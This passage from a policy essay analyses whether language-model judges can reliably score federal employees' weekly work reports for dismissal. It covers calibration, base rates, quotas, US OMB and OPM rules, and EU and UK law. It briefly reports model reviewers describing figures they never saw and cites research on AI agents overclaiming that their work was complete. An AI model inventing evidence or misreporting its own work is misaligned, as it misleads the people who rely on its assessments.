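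That disagreement did little harm at Purdue, because the programme was looking for strong applicants. An agency deciding whom to dismiss would be looking for weak employees, and the models in the Sheffield study of research articles also did badly at the low end of the scale. Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the models' scores with human scores, so nobody knows which of the three models was right about the weak statements.

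The team found that the model did substantially better when they replaced rubric phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with things a reader could check, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. An agency could write its criteria the same way, though these criteria favour people who know what to mention.

Research papers allow a stricter test, because a researcher can plant an error and see whether the model finds it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each contradicting something else in the same paper. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times as fast when the results showed 2.25. Two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when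 also told to check the claims.

The models' scores also did little to separate weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to papers that the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. A model that did this when assessing a work report would be inventing evidence about an employee.

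Both models are old, and Guo's experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that newer ones find far more real faults. Alharbi also didn't measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught, and tired reviewers miss many. But a reader could find the errors in this test from the document alone. If an inspector writes that she visited four sites when she visited three, even a perfect reader would miss it, because nothing in her five bullets will contradict it.

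### How far supervisors agree with each other

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that supervisors don't meet. Suppose two supervisors' ratings follow a bell curve and have the usual correlation of 0.52. If one supervisor puts 50 of 1,000 employees in the bottom 5%, the other's bottom 5% will include only about 13 of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.22. The model in the opening example, with 10 shared flags and a kappa of 0.16, did only slightly worse.

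This doesn't make the model's verdicts any more valid, but it does make a single supervisor's rating a poor basis for dismissal too. By the formula used earlier for weekly sales, the average rating of four supervisors would have a reliability of about 0.81, but few employees have four supervisors who know their work. Some of the disagreement between supervisors is also legitimate, since one may see how a clerk handles angry callers while another sees only the finished files.

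Supervisors are also lenient, particularly when a rating has consequences. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, pooled earlier research and found that ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when employers used them for decisions such as pay and promotion than when they used them for research or staff development. A manager has to keep working with the person they rate, and a low rating can lead to paperwork and a grievance.

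The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that about 99% of permanent federal employees outside the senior executive ranks had been rated "fully successful" or better for 2013. This doesn't prove the ratings were wrong, since most people may well do their jobs adequately, but they do little to identify the weakest employees. A model that passed everybody would have agreed with the supervisors who gave these ratings about 99% of the time, yet its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would have been 0.

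Limiting the number of top scores, as the government has now done, spreads the ratings out but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If managers choose scores to stay within the limit, as Heckman's reporting suggests, some employees will get a lower rating because no higher ones are left.

Favouritism is harder to measure, because a favourite's high rating looks the same as a good worker's. It probably explains some of the disagreement between supervisors, but the correlation of 0.52 can't be used to work out how much. Supervisors have a clear advantage over a model that reads reports, because they can watch the work, ask about it and find out why a week went badly.

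### What a model trained on ratings would inherit

An agency could train a model on past reports and their ratings, or include a few rated examples in the prompt. The Purdue team used the second, cheaper method, with about three statements at each of three levels, all scored by the coordinator. They adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched hers. This made the model stricter or more lenient as needed, but it also applied one person's standards to all 1,200 applicants.

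Training a model on the ratings of thousands of supervisors tends to cancel out their individual quirks. One manager's grudge against one employee, for example, leaves no consistent trace in the text of reports, so the model can't learn it. The model might even predict the average supervisor's opinion better than a randomly chosen supervisor would. But biases that many supervisors share and that show in the writing don't cancel out. If supervisors tend to mark down people who write non-native English, or reward long reports, the model will do the same, and the agency will record this as agreement with human judgement.

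The model would also reproduce supervisors' leniency. If supervisors rate only 1% of staff below "fully successful", a set of 10,000 reports contains just 100 examples of poor performance to learn from. Some of those low ratings will reflect a quarrel or a quota rather than the employee's work. The agency could flag more people by moving the model's cut-off, but the ratings wouldn't show whether the extra flags were right.

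Training a model on some records would make its verdicts worse. The probationary employees dismissed in February 2025, for example, were told in their letters, without evidence, that their performance was the reason. A model trained on their files would treat thousands of ordinary employees as examples of failure.

Even accurate ratings would teach a model nothing about whether an agency needs a particular job, because appraisals don't cover that.

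## From scores to a dismissal list: confidence, cut-offs and wrongful flags

After a model scores or labels 100,000 work reports, somebody has to decide which results put an employee on the dismissal list. If the model gives scores from 1 to 5, the agency picks a cut-off and flags everyone below it. If the model estimates the probability that an employee's performance is unacceptable, the agency picks a percentage and flags everyone above it. A prompt that allows only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" also has a cut-off, although nobody chose it, because software that takes the more likely word flags anyone for whom the model gives "unacceptable" a probability above 50%.

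An agency that lowers its cut-off from 90% to 60% confidence will catch more poor performers, but it will also flag more people who do their jobs well. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes the same trade-off for software that decides which factual claims to accept. A better model improves the trade-off, but the agency still has to decide how many wrong flags it will accept for each right one. Whoever writes the script can easily end up making that choice. At Veterans Affairs, one engineer's wording largely determined how readily the model called a contract "munchable".

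### Calibration in ten verdicts

A 90% confidence cut-off can be taken literally only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each verdict and a judgement of whether that verdict was right. A panel of managers could make those judgements for, say, ten verdicts by checking them against the employees' files.

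| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points fall below it, so the model is overconfident.

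Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each row: ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|, where *n* is the number of verdicts in the row and *N* the total. Here it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 10, or 18 points, which researchers usually write as 0.18. Ten verdicts are far too few for a real test, since the ECE would have fallen to 0.08 if one more of the 90% verdicts had been right.

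A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If 2% of staff are unacceptable and the model gives every employee a 2% chance of being so, its ECE is zero, but it doesn't identify any of them.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on a test set in which half the employees are unacceptable, and an agency then uses it on a workforce in which 2% are. In the test set, the odds that an employee is unacceptable start at 1 to 1, so 90% confidence in that verdict means the evidence multiplied the odds by nine. In the agency the odds start at 1 to 49, so the same evidence raises them to only 9 to 49, and the verdict would be right about 16% of the time.

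### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a model's confidence in a verdict is to ask it for a percentage. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

A programmer can instead read the probability that the model gave to the word "unacceptable" before the software picked a word. This was the standard advice for older models, but many providers no longer offer these probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI supplied them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. When a model writes out long reasoning first, the probability of the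 final word may also reveal little, because the reasoning has already settled the answer.

The third method is to run the same report several times and count how often the verdicts agree. It costs more and works with any model, but it measures only stability, which is one part of confidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 cases eight times each to decide whether an AI agent had admitted that its review was incomplete. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases. At that rate, an agency that treated eight matching verdicts as 100% confidence would claim certainty in about nine cases out of ten, including any that the model got wrong all eight times.

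Different methods of measuring confidence can give different results for the same model, so an agency has to test the one it will use. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) compared methods for GPT-4o on three sets of factual claims. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 for stated confidence and from 0.22 to 0.41 for token probabilities. A consistency measure had the lowest error on all three sets, from 0.17 to 0.30, but it compared the model's judgements under different assumptions rather than across repeated runs of the same prompt. Even an error of 0.17 would make a 90% cut-off unsafe.

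### How well calibrated model judges are

Newer results look better. Hsiao asked ten models to judge whether 2,700 short texts were faithful to their sources and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. With an ordinary prompt that included a confidence scale, calibration error ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. When Hsiao added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before answering, calibration error fell for all ten models, including the six below.

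| Model | Error with the ordinary prompt | Error with the warning and two-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The warning produced nearly all of the change in calibration, and arguing both sides had little effect on its own. Newer models were not consistently better calibrated (GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o with both prompts), so an agency would have to measure calibration again after each update. Unlike a work report, the texts also came with everything the judge needed to check them.

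Calibration can also worsen on material unlike the training questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately. When it combined their stated confidence with agreement across runs, the calibration error was 9.7% on questions like those used in training and 18.2% on others.

The evidence on graded writing is more worrying. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On yes-or-no criteria, Jev's calibration error was between 0.056 and 0.096. On most of the graded material, higher confidence went with fewer errors. But on essays by people learning English, confidence was no guide to whether a verdict was right. When a right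 verdict from Jev was compared with a wrong one, the right verdict had the higher confidence 49% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Essays are closer to free-text work reports than yes-or-no checklists are.

Asking another model to confirm a confident verdict may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded material and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The figure for the Decider was 86.5%.

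### Letting the model abstain

A language model judge doesn't have to give a verdict on everyone. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a method that lets a judge abstain when it is unsure and limits the error rate among the verdicts it does give.

The user chooses a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and runs the judge on cases with known answers. For each confidence threshold, the software counts how many verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong. It calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for sampling error, then picks the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while holding that limit below the user's maximum. If the judge's confidence on a new case is too low, the software searches the web and runs the judge again. If confidence is still too low, the judge abstains, and the case would go to a person.

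In tests on factual questions, the error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge and material, but the judges left many cases undecided. With a 5% target, they decided at most 21% of cases in the easiest set and at most 2% in the two hardest. With a 20% target, they decided between 14% and 100%. All four judges were small models, and the best current models would probably decide many more cases. But a 20% error rate is too high to justify dismissal, and although even a small model can search the web for a fact about history, it can't find out that way how well a payroll clerk worked last week.

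Another problem is that the guarantee limits errors among all verdicts, including "acceptable". If 2% of staff are unacceptable, a judge that passes everybody is wrong 2% of the time and meets a 5% target. For a dismissal list, an agency would have to apply the limit to the flags alone, and it would need enough checked flags to do so.

Related methods guarantee agreement with human raters rather than correct answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes earlier methods that did this for choices between two answers and extends the idea to longer lists of options. If such a method were applied to staff ratings, it would preserve the supervisors' leniency.

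Passing the uncertain cases to another model also helps little, so they need someone who can open the files. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this approach with the language models they had tested first, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, of whom 2% are truly unacceptable. A model correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

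| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unacceptable | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The model gives the right verdict on 94.9% of employees, but only 1,800 of its 6,700 flags, or about 27%, are right. Acceptable employees outnumber unacceptable ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among acceptable employees produces more flags than a high detection rate among unacceptable ones.

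For 95% of its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 95 of the 98,000 acceptable employees. That is a false-flag rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example. Catching more poor performers would hardly help, because even if the model caught all 2,000, only 29% of its flags would be right at the example's false-flag rate.

Nobody knows the true share of unacceptable employees, and the result depends heavily on it. OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), a proposed rule, reports that supervisors rated 0.1% of staff outside the senior executive ranks "unacceptable" in 2013. From 2022 to 2024, they rated 0.5% of these staff below "fully successful" on the five-level scale. The same model would give these results at different base rates.

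| Truly unacceptable | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

OPM argues that the recorded figures are too low because supervisors inflate ratings. It notes that 88% of federal employees say their unit meets its customers' needs always or most of the time, while public trust in government is near a record low. That comparison is weak evidence, since people distrust governments for many reasons besides the quality of employees' work. A better argument is that supervisors are under pressure to avoid conflict, and the true rate could well be several times the recorded one. But even if the true rate were 10%, a third of the flags would be wrong.

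A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first model's. Suppose another model with the same error rates screens the 6,700 people on the list. It would confirm 1,620 of the right flags and only 245 of the wrong ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right. But if it repeated 96% of the first model's wrong flags, as the language models did with Jev's most confident errors, 4,704 wrong flags would remain. At most 28% of the remaining flags would then be right, only slightly more than before the second check.

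### Fifty-two screenings a year

The five-bullets email went out every week, so a system built on it could judge each person 52 times a year. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable employees each week and its errors were independent from week to week, about 93% of those employees would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If it wrongly flagged the same people every week, the share would stay at 5%.

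The same people are more likely to be wrongly flagged repeatedly than they would be if errors were independent, because most of the known causes persist. A clerk who writes non-native English in March will still do so in April, and an analyst's reports will remain vague if security requires it. Random variation is a much smaller cause for many judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the test.

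The yearly share would still be well above 5%, because the bullets change each week and some weeks are quiet. If nine-tenths of each week's wrong flags fell on the same people and the rest fell at random, 27% of acceptable employees would get at least one flag over a year. If half the wrong flags fell at random, the share would be 75%.

An agency might respond by acting only on repeated flags, say ten or more in a year. This works well against random errors, since only about 0.02% of acceptable employees would reach ten if every error were independent. It doesn't protect the clerk whose English triggers a flag every week. Her 52 flags would look like a year of evidence, although they all come from one mistake.

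### A good reliability figure with bad verdicts at the cut-off

A vendor could answer these doubts with a reliability figure for the whole system. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such a figure may reflect the test cases more than the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Zhu chose which points went into each answer, and so knew the correct verdicts exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each point as present or absent, and 180 of the answers produced usable results.

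Zhu calculated a standard reliability statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the cases:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*s*²)

*K* is the number of items, *p* is the share of cases that satisfy an item, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have looked no more reliable. No term in the formula depends on the judge alone. When Zhu simulated a judge with the same error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A vendor could therefore get a high coefficient by testing its system on a mix of very good and very bad work reports, then sell it to an agency whose staff are mostly competent.

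Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of the individual points, and its total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals. The error rate for pass-or-fail decisions depended on the pass mark. It was 10% when an answer needed six points to pass and 3.9% when it needed four. The average answer contained about 5.5 points, so many answers were close enough to a pass mark of six that one mistake could change the result. In nearly all of its mistakes, Haiku gave credit for something that was missing. On a checklist of good work, that kind of error would protect weak employees more than it would harm sound ones.

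Zhu scored each answer only once, so the experiment shows wrong decisions near the cut-off but not whether decisions would change on a rerun. When Ayyagari reran two sets of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. The overall ranking of the AI systems under test barely changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched systems. An identical rerun altered 21.2% of the individual results but moved the total by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

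The same thing could happen with staff. Suppose 900 of 1,000 employees score far from the cut-off and their verdicts change in 0.5% of reruns, while the other 100 score close to it and their verdicts change in 40%. The agency could truthfully report that 96% of verdicts stay the same, even though 100 people's jobs could depend on which run it used.

### Weighing a wrongful dismissal against a missed poor performer

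Decision theory gives a rule for setting the cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that an employee's performance is truly unacceptable, *C* the harm of dismissing someone wrongly, and *M* the harm of keeping a poor performer. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C* for dismissal and *pM* for keeping the person, so dismissal has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*).

If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as a missed poor performer, the agency should be at least 90% sure that an employee is a poor performer before dismissing them, and if it is 19 times as bad, at least 95% sure. In the example with 100,000 employees, 27% of flags were right, so dismissing everyone flagged would make sense only if keeping a poor performer did at least 2.7 times as much harm as dismissing a good one. Few people would accept that ratio for an ordinary office job.

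Failing to identify a poor performer harms the public and the person's colleagues, and nobody files an appeal on their behalf. In its proposed rule, OPM argues that weak performance compromises "life-or-death missions" such as disaster relief and veterans' health care. It also cites a 2024 survey in which only 47% of federal employees agreed that their unit recognises differences in performance in a meaningful way.

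But the harm of waiting is usually easier to limit. A hospital can take a doubtful nurse off the ward while it investigates, and a supervisor who misses a problem this year may see it next year. Someone dismissed wrongly loses income at once, and may carry the label into every later job application, as the probationary employees did in 2025. I would put a wrongful dismissal at many times the harm of a delay, one might say of most office jobs, and the

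 cut-off for dismissal in those jobs should then be well above 90%. The law also sets its own minimum for how much proof an agency needs.

The cut-off should depend on what happens after a flag. If a manager only talks to the employee and looks at the files, a wrong flag wastes some time and causes some worry, and a much lower cut-off is reasonable. Even so, if each of the 6,700 flags took ten hours to check, the agency would need about 32 people working on them full time for a year. The 4,900 wrong flags would also do more damage if they fell mostly on people who write non-native English than if they were spread evenly across the workforce.

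### Quotas and rankings

A quota fixes the number of flags in advance, so the agency never has to decide how sure it should be before flagging someone. Suppose the agency flags the lowest-scoring 10% of its 100,000 employees. If 2% are truly unacceptable, even a perfect ranking would produce 2,000 correct flags and 8,000 wrong ones. Applying the quota to each team separately makes this worse. At the same 2% rate, about 82% of ten-person teams would have no unacceptable employees, but each would still have to name someone. In a ten-person team where three people were failing, the quota would miss two of them.

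*Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) announced rules for federal staff that took effect on 6 August. They lift a ban on forced distribution, in which an employer fixes the share of staff who receive each rating, and allow OPM to require it. They also abolish the "minimally successful" rating and the mandatory second review of the lowest rating. OPM tells employees that they now need to be "fully successful" to avoid a performance improvement plan. A wrong rating just below that level therefore has more serious consequences than before, and fewer people have to check it.

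The limit OPM has announced so far applies to high ratings. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) quotes the agency as calling it "a ceiling, not a target". The cap doesn't require managers to fail anyone, because they can still rate everyone else "fully successful". Critics quoted in E&E News' *Trump admin plans to limit high marks for feds* warned that forced distribution could lead agencies to label more people as poor performers and dismiss them. That would follow directly from a quota for low ratings, but not from the cap alone.

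OPM argues that forced distribution stops supervisors from rating everyone highly. The proposed rule cites a review of 41 studies, some of which found that forced distribution made ratings more accurate by removing leniency. Others found discrimination, a sense of unfairness and less sharing of knowledge. OPM also cites Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who recommended dividing staff into a top 20%, a middle 70% and a bottom 10%, though he called those numbers illustrative. If supervisors do rate many poor performers highly, a forced distribution will identify some of them. But the size of the bottom group would be a policy choice, and being in it would show only that a person ranked below colleagues.

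Fixed shares can also push managers to change ratings they had already decided on. *'It's The Price is Right'* (Wagner, 2026) reported a whistleblower's account that US Citizenship and Immigration Services imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted the ban, and artificially lowered ratings to fit it.

A model judge would make a quota easier to fill, because it can rank any number of employees. The agency would get a list of the length it asked for, whether or not anyone on it was failing at the job.

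## When a human official signs the decision

An official usually still has to sign each dismissal, however long the list is. The signature may mean that the official read the employee's file and reached a conclusion, or it may mean almost nothing. The acting chair of the NEH didn't enter the signature that appeared on its termination notices. One way to tell is to ask whether the official would have accepted the opposite answer from the model about the same employee, because an official who would accept either answer has left the decision to the model.

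### The principal-basis test

The US government's policy on its own use of AI is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. M-25-21 classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights or access to employment.

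OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including those that concern the terms and conditions of federal employment, such as performance management, termination and recommendations for discipline. The presumption would therefore apply to an agency that scored work reports to find people to dismiss. To rebut it, an official would have to explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

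OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a model's score can qualify even if a supervisor's account carries as much weight. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding an official's signature isn't enough to avoid the safeguards. But the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency that believes its officials make the real decisions could therefore argue that the presumption doesn't apply.

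For a high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice;
2. write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who didn't develop the system review it, and get an official's signature accepting the risk;
3. monitor the system for harm and for changes after deployment;
4. train the people who operate it to interpret its output;
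5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
7. let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

OMB sets no maximum error rate. It tells agencies to plan for switching off a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but leaves them to decide what that level is. The sixth safeguard may also be hard to provide for appraisals. OMB lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process, but the appraisal rules that Kupor announced in July 2026 stop employees from challenging a rating through grievance procedures.

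Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these safeguards, and they must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out of them "when possible". The pilot exemption makes sense for testing a summarising tool, but it would be a poor fit for a trial that led to dismissals, because the employees would still be out of work after the trial ended. The intelligence agencies are exempt from all these requirements.

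### OPM's reading for hiring

On 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies how OPM would apply the test to recruitment. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor argues that these three steps "supply the decision's own justification", so the decision no longer rests on the model's output. Kupor doesn't claim that oversight alone exempts a system.

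In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, says that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and Starr argues that a personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misuse while other people get the benefit. In Starr's example, a model helps check minimum qualifications by highlighting the relevant lines of a résumé. This is a good case for OPM's reading, since an official can see in seconds whether a résumé lists the required licence.

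Kupor's memo calls the test "functional, not formal" and says that an output can be a principal basis for a decision even when a person formally approves the result. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice ratify outputs without reading the underlying record, or if their reasons for rejecting an applicant merely restate the model's. Officials should justify each decision from the source documents, and agencies should check accuracy by sampling, especially for verdicts that would remove someone from consideration.

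The conditions are weaker for scores. A model may score applicants against a crediting plan, the agency's scoring guide for a vacancy, and the official may check how it derived the score "in summary form". This is a real check on points awarded for years of experience, but when the plan awards points for initiative, the official can confirm only that the score is one of many that would look reasonable.

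Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how OPM applies the principal-basis test. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries said that agencies have often used similar logic in their public inventories of AI systems, where they don't call a tool high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision. A tool can therefore have a large effect on the outcome without any of the safeguards. Anex-Ries considered the most striking example to be OPM's conclusion that AI used to assess and summarise individual applicants is generally not high-impact.

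Part of the disagreement between OPM and its critic, Anex-Ries, is that OPM asks what justifies a decision, while Anex-Ries is concerned with what influences it. Suppose a model flags a payroll clerk, and her manager opens her file, finds three late timesheets and gives her a poor rating because of them. On OPM's reasoning, the model's output might not be a principal basis for the rating, since the manager's reasons come entirely from the file. But if ten colleagues were late just as often and nobody opened their files, the clerk got the rating because the model flagged her. OMB recognises this kind of risk in M-25-21, where it says that people may not know how much AI influenced a decision they made.

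I find Anex-Ries's objection more persuasive for dismissals than for hiring, a critic of the memo could reasonably add, because a hiring

 official has to assess every applicant anyway, whereas managers rarely search the files of ordinary employees for faults. The cost of erring on the side of caution is also modest. As both Anex-Ries and Kupor point out, agencies may still use a system that they have labelled high-impact.

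### No matching guidance on appraisal or dismissal

The August memo covers only hiring, and OPM's reasoning doesn't easily extend to dismissal. An official can check a minimum qualification by comparing a document with a written requirement, but a manager deciding whether someone's work is unacceptable has to know what they did over months, and much of that isn't in any document a model has summarised.

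OPM seems not to have published an equivalent for appraisal or dismissal. Kupor's July memo on the new appraisal rules doesn't mention AI, though it states that supervisors "remain responsible for assessing performance". *Additional Guidance for Agency Implementation of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Hinton, 2026) lists the topics of a new manual for the officials who run appraisal systems, and AI isn't among them. The overview of that manual, OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026), says that meetings at which managers compare ratings across teams do not replace the supervisor's judgement. That principle isn't a rule about models, but it would presumably apply to them too.

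The gap may soon matter. In the August memo, Kupor promises new AI features in several of OPM's software tools, including USA Performance, which agencies use for appraisals. An agency that wanted to use those features to help rate its staff would have to apply M-25-21 itself. It would start by presuming that the use is high-impact, and it couldn't cite OPM's hiring examples as a ruling on dismissals.

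### European and British tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job clearly counts. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but these exemptions come with safeguards, such as the right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify the contract exemption.

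Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so a signature alone is not enough to avoid the article. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had shown little more than symbolic involvement.

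Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some scores. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would deny having made the decision.

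The SCHUFA test depends on what people do with a score, so carefully worded reasons for a dismissal may not be enough. If a central personnel office scored staff, and managers then dismissed nearly everyone with a low score, the scoring might count as the decision. The ruling involved two separate companies, however, so an employer that scored its own staff could argue that the ruling doesn't apply directly. That employer would still have to show that its managers' reviews were meaningful.

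The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended for decisions about promotion or termination, or for evaluating workers' performance. Not every AI system used in employment is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the system does only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision.

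But that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the GDPR definition of profiling, which the AI Act uses, includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A model that scored individual work reports would almost certainly remain high-risk, even if a manager properly reviewed every score. Under OPM's reasoning about hiring, by contrast, the same review could take a system out of the high-impact category and free the agency from the extra safeguards. Using a model to judge only whether a post was necessary might not count as profiling if the model used no information about the person in it, but five bullets about someone's week are clearly information about that person.

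Under the Act, employers must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must help these people override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed many of the Act's high-risk obligations. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the date for Annex III systems, including those for employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and some systems already on the market by then will have a grace period.

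The UK moved away from the EU approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Most such decisions are now lawful under data protection law if the person is given information about the decision and can respond to it, get human intervention on request and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. British data protection law therefore doesn't forbid fully automated dismissal outright, although employment law would still apply.

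### How often people follow a wrong recommendation

All these rules depend on a reviewer who can disagree with the machine, but in experiments many reviewers go along with it even when it is wrong.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, but an official working through a long list may not be much more careful.

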